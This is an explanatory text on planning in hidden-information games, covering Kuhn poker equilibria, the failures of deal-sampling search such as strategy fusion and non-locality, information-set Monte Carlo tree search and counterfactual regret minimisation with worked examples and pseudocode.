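# Planning and learning in multi-agent games with hidden information

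## Games with hidden information and what it means to play them well

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties act and the result for each depends on what all of them do. A game has hidden information when at least one party must choose without knowing something relevant that another party knows. Poker has hidden information because players cannot see their opponents' cards, while chess does not because both players see the whole board. Hidden information changes what good play is, because a poker player has to work out what an opponent's bets reveal about the opponent's cards and what her own bets reveal about hers.

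Many situations outside card games also involve hidden information. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction knows what the lot is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. A seller in a negotiation does not know the buyer's limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers auctions and monopoly pricing alongside algorithms developed around poker. In security problems, a patrol searches for an intruder it cannot see. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) uses a toy version in which two visible pursuers chase an invisible evader across a map of 11 points, and the evader wins by surviving three turns. The evader's moves are hidden, unlike the actions in poker, where only the cards are private.

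### A poker game with three cards

Ordinary poker is far too large to work through by hand. In 1950, Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* introduced a version small enough to solve completely, and researchers still test new algorithms on it.

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and draw one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one either checks, which adds nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, player two either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, player two either checks too or bets one chip, and if player two bets, player one must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card takes the pot, gaining one chip if both players checked and two chips if one bet and the other called. A player who folds loses the ante.

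A game tree shows everything that can happen in a game, with a branch for each possible move. Kuhn poker's tree starts with a chance move, the deal, which game theorists treat as the action of an extra player with fixed and known probabilities. There are 3 × 2 = 6 possible deals, each with probability 1/6. The same five betting sequences can follow each deal: check-check, check-bet-fold, check-bet-call, bet-fold and bet-call. The tree therefore contains 30 complete plays and 24 points at which a player has to decide.

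The players cannot treat those 24 points as 24 separate decisions. Suppose player two holds the queen and faces a bet. Player one has either the jack or the king, but player two cannot tell which, so she has to act the same way in both situations. An information set is the collection of all situations that a player cannot tell apart when acting, given everything that player has seen. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets (three cards, two betting situations), so the game has 12, each containing two of the 24 decision points.

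Chance alone does not create this kind of hidden information. Burch (2017) points out in *Time and Space* that backgammon players do not know the next dice roll, but neither player knows more about it than the other. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, but it does have hidden information, because it can be pictured as one player choosing first and concealing the choice while the other decides.

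### Strategies, reach probabilities and memory

A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. Probabilities matter because a predictable player is easy to beat. Schmid notes that in rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while choosing each gesture with probability one third breaks even on average against anyone.

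One could instead list every complete deterministic plan and randomise over the list. Kuhn counted 27 such plans for player one and 64 for player two. The list grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so a player with 30 two-way decisions can have about a billion plans. Storing probabilities at each information set takes far less memory.

The reach probability of a point in the tree is the chance that play arrives there under given strategies, calculated as the product of the probabilities along the path. If player one bets a third of the time with a jack and player two calls a third of the time with a queen, the play "jack against queen, bet, call" has probability 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54. Player two can also use reach probabilities to infer what a bet implies about player one's card. When player two holds the queen, player one is equally likely to hold the jack or the king before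 the betting starts, so after a bet their relative likelihood depends only on how often player one bets with each.

All this assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Player one, facing a bet after checking, still knows her card and knows that she checked. Without perfect recall, a player may abandon a plan that was best in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes an absent-minded driver who gets 0 for leaving a motorway at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember how many he has passed. If he has to choose one action for both exits, the best plan is to keep driving, for a payoff of 1. Yet when he reaches an exit, he reckons it is equally likely to be either one, so turning off is worth 2 on average, and he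 abandons the plan. With perfect recall, a plan that is best in advance stays best as it unfolds. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) adds that no real game against people can force a player to forget, which is why most research assumes perfect recall.

### Why honest betting loses

A best response is the strategy that earns the most when the other players' strategies are fixed. If player two holds the queen and faces a bet, folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If x is the probability that the bettor holds the jack, calling earns 2x − 2(1 − x) = 4x − 2 on average, which is better than −1 exactly when x is above 1/4. Player two's best response is therefore to call if more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs and to fold if fewer are.

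An honest player one bets every king and never bets the jack. Her bet then always means a king, so player two folds every queen, and player one wins only the ante with a king. The table below compares this player with one who also bets a third of her jacks. Both versions of player one check every queen and then call a bet with it two times in three, which is the best calling rate for the honest plan as well. Player two always bets or calls with the king and checks the queen after a check. How often player two bluffs with the jack doesn't affect the averages, so the table leaves those bluffs out. The entries are player one's average winnings in chips.

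| Deal (player one / player two) | Honest, queens fold | Honest, queens call | Bluffing, queens fold | Bluffing, queens call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack / queen | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | −4/3 |
| Jack / king | −1 | −1 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Queen / jack | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen / king | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| King / jack | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| King / queen | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Average over six deals | −1/9 | +1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |

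An honest player does well against an opponent who keeps calling, but loses 1/9 of a chip per hand to one who notices the pattern and folds. The bluffing player loses half as much, whatever player two does with the queen. One bluff for every three honest bets makes x exactly 1/4, where calling and folding are equally good.

A bluff need not sacrifice chips on the current hand for a later gain. If player two calls with the queen a third of the time, betting the jack breaks even on average against a queen and loses 2 chips against a king, for an average loss of 1 chip. Checking the jack and folding to any bet also loses 1 chip. If player two never calls with the queen, betting the jack loses only half a chip on average, so bluffing is better.

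### Equilibrium and the value of the game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. Kuhn found every equilibrium of his game. Player two has one equilibrium strategy, and player one has a family of them, one for each value of a number α from 0 to 1/3. The twelve entries below correspond to the twelve information sets.

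| Card | Player one, first action | Player one, after check and bet | Player two, after a check | Player two, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | check | call with probability α + 1/3 | check | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

The bluffing player in the earlier comparison uses α = 1/3. At the other extreme, α = 0, player one never opens the betting, even with a king. She has no bets to disguise, so she doesn't need to bluff, and she makes up for not betting by sometimes catching player two's bluffs. Player one therefore needs to bluff only if she bets her kings, while player two bluffs in every equilibrium.

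Kuhn also showed that optimal play depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante. If the bet is smaller than the ante, player one has a single optimal strategy, in which she always bets the king and sometimes bluffs. If the bet is between one and two antes, she never opens the betting. If the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the game is even.

In standard Kuhn poker, player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both players use equilibrium strategies. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, every equilibrium gives a player the same average result, called the value of the game. As Burch explains, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent, even one who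 knows the strategy and plays a best response to it. Player one can therefore limit her average loss to 1/18 of a chip, and player two can guarantee an average win of at least that much.

This guarantee is the main reason to aim for equilibrium. A program that has it does not need to model its opponent. It can still lose one or more hands, but Schmid observes that if the players take turns in both seats, an equilibrium player cannot lose on average. The players also don't need to coordinate on which equilibrium to use, since any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

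An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result, but it can earn less than a strategy suited to a particular opponent. The bluffing player in the first table earns −1/18 against an opponent who calls with every queen, where the honest player would have earned +1/18. An equilibrium strategy does profit from blunders such as calling with a jack, but it may gain nothing from an opponent who calls too often. Adapting to the opponent can earn much more. In *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a program that adapts to its opponent's past hands won about 0.38 units per hand of Kuhn poker against a pool of deliberately flawed players, while a version trained only against copies of itself won about 0.03.

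### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

In large games programs only approximate an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is exploitability. For a single strategy s₁ of player one it is

exploitability(s₁) = v₁ − min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂)

where v₁ is the value of the game to player one, u₁ is her average winnings, and the minimum runs over everything player two could do. It is what a best-responding opponent gains compared with equilibrium play. The honest bettor's worst case is −1/9, so her exploitability is −1/18 − (−1/9) = 1/18 of a chip per hand. An equilibrium strategy scores zero.

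Burch scores a pair of strategies by averaging what each player would win with a best response to the other's strategy. If the honest bettor meets Kuhn's player two, player two's best response earns +1/9 and player one's earns −1/18, so the average is 1/36. Some papers add the two numbers, which doubles the figure, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to check which method each one used. In very large games, finding the exact best response becomes impractical, and testers use estimates and bounds instead.

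A strategy with a low score can still include poor moves. An equilibrium strategy may play badly at information sets that the opponent's equilibrium strategy never reaches, because poor moves there do not lower the guaranteed result. Burch mentions stricter versions of equilibrium that rule out such moves.

### Where the guarantee stops

In a general-sum game, the players' interests may be partly shared and partly opposed, and an equilibrium is a much less appealing target. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the example of a couple choosing between a film and a football match. Monica gets 2 and Gary 1 if both go to the film, Monica gets 1 and Gary 2 if both go to the match, and each gets 0 if they go to different places. Both joint outings are equilibria. But if each plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, Monica goes to the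 film, Gary goes to the match, and both get 0.

A third player causes similar problems even when the winnings still sum to zero. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card, has 48 information sets and 601 nodes in its game tree. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) identifies equilibria in which player two can shift up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player one to player three without reducing her own winnings, and player one cannot prevent it. The paper also shows that if players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium.

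### Three things that may be hidden

In Kuhn poker, the hidden information is a card, which is part of the current state of the game. This is imperfect information, where the players know the rules and payoffs but cannot see everything that has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from incomplete information, where a player does not know some feature of the game itself, such as what another player wants.

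A small change to Kuhn poker shows why the difference matters. Suppose player two hates being bluffed and values catching a bluff at an extra half chip. Her payoff for calling a jack with the queen is now 2.5, so calling is worthwhile once more than 2/9 of the bets are bluffs, instead of 1/4. To keep her indifferent, player one should bluff twice for every seven honest bets, slightly less often than the original one for every three. A player one who has memorised Kuhn's solution and does not know about this preference will bluff too much, and she cannot discover the mistake from the original game tree because its payoffs are wrong.

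Other players' strategies and beliefs may be hidden even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. In poker, player one may not know whether an opponent will fold queens, which depends on how often the opponent expects player one to bluff. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, though it may win less than a strategy tailored to that opponent. This guarantee does not cover mistakes about the players' preferences. The economist John Harsanyi dealt with unknown preferences by treating them as hidden information assigned by an imagined chance move at the start of the game, like a card dealt face down.

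Papers do not always distinguish between the terms. Murgoci and colleagues, for example, describe poker as having incomplete information when they mean that some cards are hidden.

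## Why chess-style search gives wrong answers when information is hidden

Chess programs search for a move by playing out possible continuations, judging where each one leads, and picking the move with the best result. The main obstacle to using this search in poker is that it relies on two properties of chess that poker lacks. Hidden cards also make the tree of continuations bigger, but a program that ignores these differences can go wrong however much computing time it has.

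### Search when both players see everything

Minimax search works backwards from the end of the game. One move before the end, the player to move picks the result that suits her best, and that result becomes the value of the position. Repeating this step gives a value to each earlier position, back to the current one. Schmid describes a choice between a chess move that wins a pawn against any reply and one that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. If a pawn counts 1 and a queen 9, minimax values the first move at +1 and the second at −9, because it scores each move by the opponent's best reply.

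Few games are small enough to search to the end, so most programs stop after some number of moves and estimate the value of each position they reach. Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm did this two moves ahead, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo also combined search with estimated values.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates values by simulating games. Each simulation follows the tree built so far, usually adds one new position, finishes the game with random moves and updates the average result of every move it passed through. To divide its time between promising and neglected moves, a common version picks the move with the highest value of

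average result + c √(ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the position, n counts how often the program has tried this move there, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.

Both methods need each position to have a single value that depends only on what can happen afterwards. A program can then solve the part of the tree below a position without looking at the rest. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) that two-player zero-sum games without hidden information meet these conditions, so a program that knows the values can use them to find its best next move.

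### Dealing out the hidden cards at random

One shortcut is to deal the unseen cards at random in a way that fits the play so far, solve that deal as if all the cards lay face up, and repeat this for many deals. Researchers call this method perfect information Monte Carlo, or determinization. GIB, a bridge program that Matthew Ginsberg introduced in 1998, used it to choose which card to play. GIB played the card a with the largest total of μ(a, d) over its sampled deals, where μ(a, d) is the score from playing card a in deal d with all hands visible.

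Even generating deals that fit the observations can be hard. Bridge and skat programs do it with code written for the particular game. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games finding even one such deal is intractable in the worst case, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

A game with one coin illustrates the more basic problem. The coin lies under a cup, and the player first decides whether to pass or guess. If she passes, she gets 0.5. If she guesses, she then names heads or tails, and gets +1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. Guessing gives her 0 on average, so she should pass.

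The shortcut gets this wrong because the solver sees the coin in every deal. It names heads when the coin shows heads and tails when it shows tails, scoring +1 each time. The average for guessing is therefore +1 no matter how many deals are sampled, so the program chooses to guess and gives up half a point per game.

This error is called strategy fusion. The solver uses a different strategy in each deal, but the real player cannot tell the deals apart and has to use the same strategy in all of them. The error comes from later decisions, which the solver makes knowing how the coin landed. If the player instead chose between pass, heads and tails in a single step, the shortcut would average +1 and −1 for each guess, value both guesses at 0 and correctly pass.

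Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* that strategy fusion leads to a bad move only when a safer alternative exists. If passing lost half a point, guessing would be the right choice, and the program would make it while still overestimating the value of guessing.

The shortcut also assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose the player could give up 0.1 of her payoff to look under the cup before guessing. Looking is her best option, worth 0.9, but the program values a blind guess at 1, so it never looks. *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made this objection to the method, which they called "averaging over clairvoyance", and that Ginsberg saw the same weakness in GIB. Such a program also won't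 make a play to hide its own cards, because the opponents can already see them in every sampled deal.

### When the best move depends on what can no longer happen

Ian Frank and David Basin studied the method in bridge and, in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), traced its failures to two distinct problems, strategy fusion and non-locality. Non-locality arises because the value of a position in a game with hidden information can depend on parts of the tree that do not lie below it.

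Suppose player one has seen whether a card is red or black, and player two has not. If the card is red, player one has a move that wins at once. If it is black, that move loses, so she passes the turn to player two, who must name the colour. Player two should say black, because player one would already have won if the card were red. A program that deals red and black cards equally often in its simulations rates both answers the same.

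Better beliefs would fix that case. Player two could weight the colours by their reach probabilities, just as a player in Kuhn poker works out what a bet implies about the bettor's card. But correct beliefs are not always enough, as an example in *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) shows.

Player one names left or right without knowing which of two equally likely situations she is in. In situation A, the game ends after her choice, and she gets 1 for left and 0 for right. In situation B, player two also names a side without having heard her choice. Player one gets 3 from player two if the sides match and nothing otherwise. On its own, B is a matching game in which naming each side half the time looks best.

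If player two does that, however, player one can always name left and earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. Let q be the probability that player two names left. Player one's averages are then

left: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3q
right: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3(1 − q)

These are both equal to 1 when q = 1/3, which is player two's best strategy. If the payoff for left in situation A were 2 instead of 1, the best q would fall to 1/6. Situation A has been ruled out by the time player two acts, but player two's best strategy still depends on a payoff there.

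In equilibrium, player one names each side half the time, so player two's correct belief is an even split. Against an even split, both of player two's answers earn the same payoff. A search that starts from player two's decision therefore cannot find the one-third and two-thirds mixture, even with exactly the right beliefs. To find it, the search must also account for player one's incentive to name left.

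### Stopping early and giving each position a number

Chess programs also search a few moves deep and assign a value to each position where the search stops. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show how this fails when information is hidden, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The table gives player one's points.

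| Player one's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which player one chooses rock, paper and scissors. Her average payoff is p − 2s against rock, 2s − r against paper and 2r − 2p against scissors. For none of these to be negative, we need p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p, so r, p and 2s must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

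The game can also be treated as a sequence in which player one chooses first and hides her choice. A search one move deep needs a value for each of the three positions that can follow. If player two plays the equilibrium strategy, rock earns 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0, and paper and scissors also earn 0. These equal values give the search no basis for choosing 40/40/20 over any other mixture. Against an opponent who always plays rock, breaking the tie by choosing each move a third of the time loses a third of a point per round on average, and always choosing scissors loses 2 points per round.

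The zeros are already exactly right for equilibrium play, so a more accurate evaluation would not help. But they are right only while player two keeps to 40/40/20, and player two has no reason to do so once player one chooses scissors more often. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues make the general point that an action's value may depend on the probability with which a player chooses it. A bluff in poker, for example, is worth less the more often a player bluffs, whereas a good chess move stays good however often one plays it.

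Sound methods therefore either evaluate a whole set of possible situations together with their probabilities (a public belief state), or let the opponent choose among several ways of continuing from the point where the search stops. Neither approach relies on a single value for each position.

### Why bridge and skat programs did well anyway

Ginsberg called pre-1994 bridge programs "hopelessly weak". Long and colleagues report that by 2001 GIB was arguably the strongest bridge program in the world and played at roughly the level of human experts. Most of its strength came from solving sampled deals, but it also used other techniques to correct the errors this caused. Those errors are easy to find in problems from bridge books. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports a test on a large set of these problems. Sampling deals solved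 66% of them, while the paper's own method, designed to limit both faults, solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the expert text the problems came from.

Skat, a German game for three players with 32 cards, gives a better idea of how much the shortcut loses in ordinary play. Long and colleagues took 3,000 deals that were still undecided with three tricks to go and compared the shortcut with a solution from counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play. The shortcut lost 0.42 tournament points per deal. Only about 15% of deals are still undecided at that stage, so the loss averages 0.063 points over all deals, or about 11 points in a 180-deal tournament. The standard deviation of a player's tournament score due to luck is far larger, at 778 points. The algorithm isn't proven to converge with three players, so the benchmark may not be optimal, and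 the comparison covers only the last three tricks.

To explain why the method works in some games, Long and colleagues measured three properties of game trees:

- Leaf correlation is the chance that a player's last choice makes no difference to the result.
- Bias is how far the results favour one side.
- The disambiguation factor is how quickly a player's information sets shrink as play goes on.

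They then generated 10,000 small artificial games for each combination of these properties and had the shortcut play against an equilibrium strategy. It did worst when leaf correlation was low. The coin game is an extreme case, since naming heads instead of tails always reverses the result. A solver that is given the coin's position finds a winning choice at the end of every line, so it treats the earlier decision as unimportant. The shortcut did much better when the disambiguation factor was very high, because all the hidden information soon became visible.

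Each play in skat and hearts reveals a card. Both games had leaf correlations between 0.8 and nearly 1 and disambiguation factors of about 0.6. In artificial games with similar measurements, the shortcut lost only about 0.1 points per game against equilibrium play, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

Kuhn poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, because no card is revealed until the end. Against an equilibrium opponent, the shortcut still earned the value of the game from both seats, since it never made an outright blunder. Against a best response, it averaged −0.083 chips per hand as player one and −0.166 as player two. Its exploitability was therefore about 0.03 chips per hand in the first seat and 0.22 in the second, which is four times the 1/18 of a chip that player two should win. In the artificial games, the shortcut played only against equilibrium opponents,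 and Long and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent looking for its mistakes could do much better there too.

### One tree for everything a player cannot tell apart

Strategy fusion comes from solving each deal separately. To counter this, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, still sample deals but delay giving the solver the hidden information. In the coin game, a delay of one decision is enough, because the program then has to compare heads with tails before the coin is revealed. In any finite game, a long enough delay removes strategy fusion, but the program has to search more of the real game first.

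Cowling and colleagues went further with information-set Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a single tree whose nodes each stand for an information set of the searching player. Each simulation deals the hidden information at random and then follows only moves that are legal in that deal, but all simulations update the same averages. In the coin game, "heads" scores +1 in half the simulations and −1 in the other half, so its average settles near 0, and the program passes.

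An opponent's legal moves can differ from deal to deal, so N in the exploration formula must now count only the visits on which the move was available. Otherwise, a move that is legal in one deal out of a hundred would look underexplored every time it appeared, and the program would waste simulations on it. When opponents can also make hidden moves, the program needs a separate tree for each player, so that no simulated player reacts to a move they could not have seen.

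The method beat solving each deal separately in *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with concealed pieces, and in a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's marks. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, the two approaches performed about equally. Strategy fusion did little harm there, and merging the deals into one tree gave each node far more branches to explore.

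Non-locality remains a problem. In the left-or-right game, a search that starts from player two's information set still samples both possibilities equally and recommends an even split. Lisý and colleagues found that two variants of the method became more exploitable as their time per move increased in a six-card version of Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes and learn only who won each bid.

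Their algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling, starts every simulation at the beginning of the game and sometimes explores situations that play has already ruled out. This lets it account for influences like the payoff in situation A, and it converges to equilibrium given enough time, which can be a lot. With one second per move in 13-card Goofspiel, it won only 28% and 35% of its matches as first player against the two variants of information-set search. It also lost to both in a small poker game with a tenth of a second per move. In the larger of two versions of the bidding game Liar's Dice, it was level or slightly ahead with five seconds per move. When time is short, a program may gain more from avoiding plain blunders than from hiding its information well.

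### How much better beliefs help

Cowling and colleagues sampled the hidden information uniformly, without inferring anything from how opponents had played. They defended this choice by citing an earlier result that even a perfect model of the opponent improved play only slightly in a simplified version of Dou Di Zhu. But they accepted that inferring an opponent's cards is one of the keys to playing poker well.

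Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, tested whether a program that samples deals benefits from estimates of how probable each possibility is, or only needs a list of what is possible. They used Goofspiel with 13 cards and a small version of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. The constraint-based version of the program tracks which identities each piece could still have. For example, a piece that moves cannot be a flag or a bomb, and ruling those out may determine what another piece is. The probabilistic version also estimates how likely each remaining identity is, using an approximation method called belief propagation.

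Each pair of programs played 1,000 matches. In both games, the probabilistic version of a program won 50.1% to 50.9% of its matches against the constraint-based version. Chance alone could produce differences this small, and 1,000 matches may be too few to detect a true advantage of one or two percentage points. The choice of search made a bigger difference. Programs that built a search tree beat programs that only averaged random playouts in 54% to 59% of the small Stratego matches and about 79% to 81% of the Goofspiel matches.

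The probabilities in this experiment are based on which arrangements of pieces fit the rules and the observations. They do not account for how an opponent with a given piece would have behaved, which is the kind of reasoning a poker player uses to read a bet. Both versions also solve sampled deals, so strategy fusion affects them equally. Morenville and Piette expect detailed beliefs to matter more in games where the uncertainty lasts longer, and for programs that use them directly in planning.

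## Computing a strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation

A search that starts from the current decision can miss the best strategy, as the left-or-right game showed. One remedy is to compute strategies for the entire game before play starts. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) does this by having two simulated players play the game repeatedly and adjusting the strategy at every information set after each round. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and tested it on poker, where the incomplete information is the hidden cards. In *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025), Fu, Liu and colleagues still call CFR the foundational algorithm for approximating equilibria in such games.

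### Regret in a game with one decision

A player's regret for an action is how much better she would have done over past rounds by always taking that action. Neller and Lanctot illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. A player throws rock, her opponent throws paper, and she loses a point. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors +1, so her regret is 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock.

Regret matching turns these numbers into the next strategy. It ignores negative regrets and chooses each action with probability

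p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a so far, or 0 if that total is negative, and the sum covers all actions. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability. The player's next throw is therefore paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose she throws scissors and meets rock. This round adds regrets of 1 for rock and 2 for paper, so the totals are 1, 3 and 2, and she next plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

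Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who does the same arithmetic can predict her bias and take advantage of it. The damage is limited, because total regret cannot grow quickly. In each round, an action's regret changes by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff of the strategy in use. The strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so if we multiply each change by the action's current positive regret and add up the results, we get exactly zero. The sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows each round by no more than the sum of the squared changes. With |A| actions and payoffs that span a range Δ, that is at most |A|Δ² per round. After T rounds no single regret can exceed Δ√(|A|T), and dividing by T gives

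average regret ≤ Δ√|A| / √T

In rock-paper-scissors, Δ is 2 and |A| is 3, so the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.035 points. The payoffs of the three gestures add up to zero against any throw, so the best fixed gesture cannot have lost on average. A player who uses regret matching for 10,000 rounds therefore expects to lose an average of at most 0.035 points per round, even if her opponent knows her probabilities each time.

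### From one decision to a whole game

One could run regret matching on Kuhn poker by treating each of player one's 27 complete plans as an action, but larger games have far too many plans for this. CFR instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set. *Learning in extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) explains that player one in Kuhn poker needs six of these copies, and that any other method that keeps regret low could replace regret matching.

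Each local learner needs a payoff for each of its actions, even though the hand may continue for several moves and the player does not know the opponent's card. CFR uses the counterfactual value. For player i, information set I and action a, it is

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × w(h, a)

The sum runs over the situations h that make up I. w(h, a) is the player's average payoff if play reaches h, she takes action a, and everyone follows the current strategies from then on. π₋ᵢ(h) is the reach probability of h without the player's own contribution, which is the product of the probabilities of the chance moves and the opponent's choices on the way to h. The value is called counterfactual because it is calculated as if the player had deliberately steered towards h.

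Including the opponent's choices makes the value reflect what a bet reveals about the bettor's card. Leaving out the player's own choices lets the algorithm keep learning at every information set, even those her current strategy never reaches. If player one currently bets every queen, she never faces a bet after checking one. She still needs to know how to respond to that bet, because otherwise she cannot tell whether checking would be better.

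The regret that one iteration adds for action a is

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ σ(I, b) v(I, b)

where σ(I, b) is the current probability of action b and the sum covers all actions at I. CFR adds these regrets up over all iterations and applies regret matching to the totals to get the next strategy. It also keeps a running average of its strategies:

average σ(I, a) = Σ πᵢ(I) σ(I, a) / Σ πᵢ(I)

Both sums run over iterations. The average strategy is weighted by πᵢ(I), the player's own contribution to reaching I, while regrets are weighted by everyone else's.

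For a two-player zero-sum game, the complete procedure is:

```
set R(I,a) and S(I,a) to 0 everywhere
repeat T times:
    at every information set I:
        σ(I,·) = positive parts of R(I,·), scaled to sum to 1
                 (equal probabilities if none is positive)
    walk(start of game, 1, 1, 1)
return S(I,·), scaled to sum to 1, at every I

walk(h, p1, p2, pc):
    if the game is over at h: return player one's payoff
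    if chance moves at h, with probabilities f(a):
        return the sum of f(a) × walk(h+a, p1, p2, pc × f(a))
    I = information set containing h;  i = player to move
    for each action a:
        w(a) = walk(h+a, ...) with p_i multiplied by σ(I,a)
    w = sum of σ(I,a) × w(a)
    for each action a:
        gain = w(a) − w for player one, w − w(a) for player two
        R(I,a) = R(I,a) + pc × (opponent's p) × gain
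        S(I,a) = S(I,a) + p_i × σ(I,a)
    return w
```

The numbers p1, p2 and pc are the contributions of player one, player two and chance to the reach probability of h. R holds the regrets, and S holds the weighted sum of past strategies. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets with two actions each, so R and S together hold 48 numbers. Each walk visits all 24 decision points.

### One update in Kuhn poker

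At the start there are no regrets, so both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Take player two with the queen, facing a bet. Player one holds the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player one bets half the time with either card, so each situation has a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The counterfactual values are

call: 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0
fold: 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6

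The current strategy calls and folds with equal probability and is worth −1/12. The regret for calling is therefore 0 − (−1/12) = +1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so player two always calls with the queen in the next iteration, although in equilibrium she calls one time in three.

The same calculation at all 12 information sets gives the following regrets for betting or calling. Checking or folding has the same regret with the opposite sign.

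| Card | Player one, first action | Player one, after check and bet | Player two, after a check | Player two, after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +1/8 | −1/12 | +1/24 | −1/12 |
| Queen | +1/8 | +1/12 | +1/24 | +1/12 |
| King | +1/8 | +1/4 | +1/24 | +1/4 |

In the second iteration, both players bet with every card whenever they can, and they call any bet with a queen or king and fold a jack. Betting looked good in the first iteration because opponents who choose at random fold half the time, even with a king. Now that opponents always call with a queen or king, betting a jack loses 2 chips every time, while checking and then folding loses only 1. Player one's regret for checking the jack rises by 1/3 to 5/24 and her regret for betting it stays at 1/8, so in the third iteration she bets it with probability 3/8.

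### Why the average is the result

Each new strategy responds to how the opponent has played so far, and the opponent then responds to it. When a bluff has worked, its regret rises and the player bluffs more, which gives the opponent a reason to call more and makes bluffing less effective. The strategies tend to swing around the equilibrium, and it is their average that CFR guarantees will approach it. Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood point about the algorithm.

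The average also starts out badly. In the first two iterations, player one bet jacks as often as kings, so half the bets player two faced with a queen were bluffs. Calling breaks even when a quarter are bluffs, so player two's third strategy still always calls with the queen. The average calling rate goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6, away from the equilibrium rate of 1/3. It falls only after player one has bluffed rarely enough for long enough that folding builds up positive regret.

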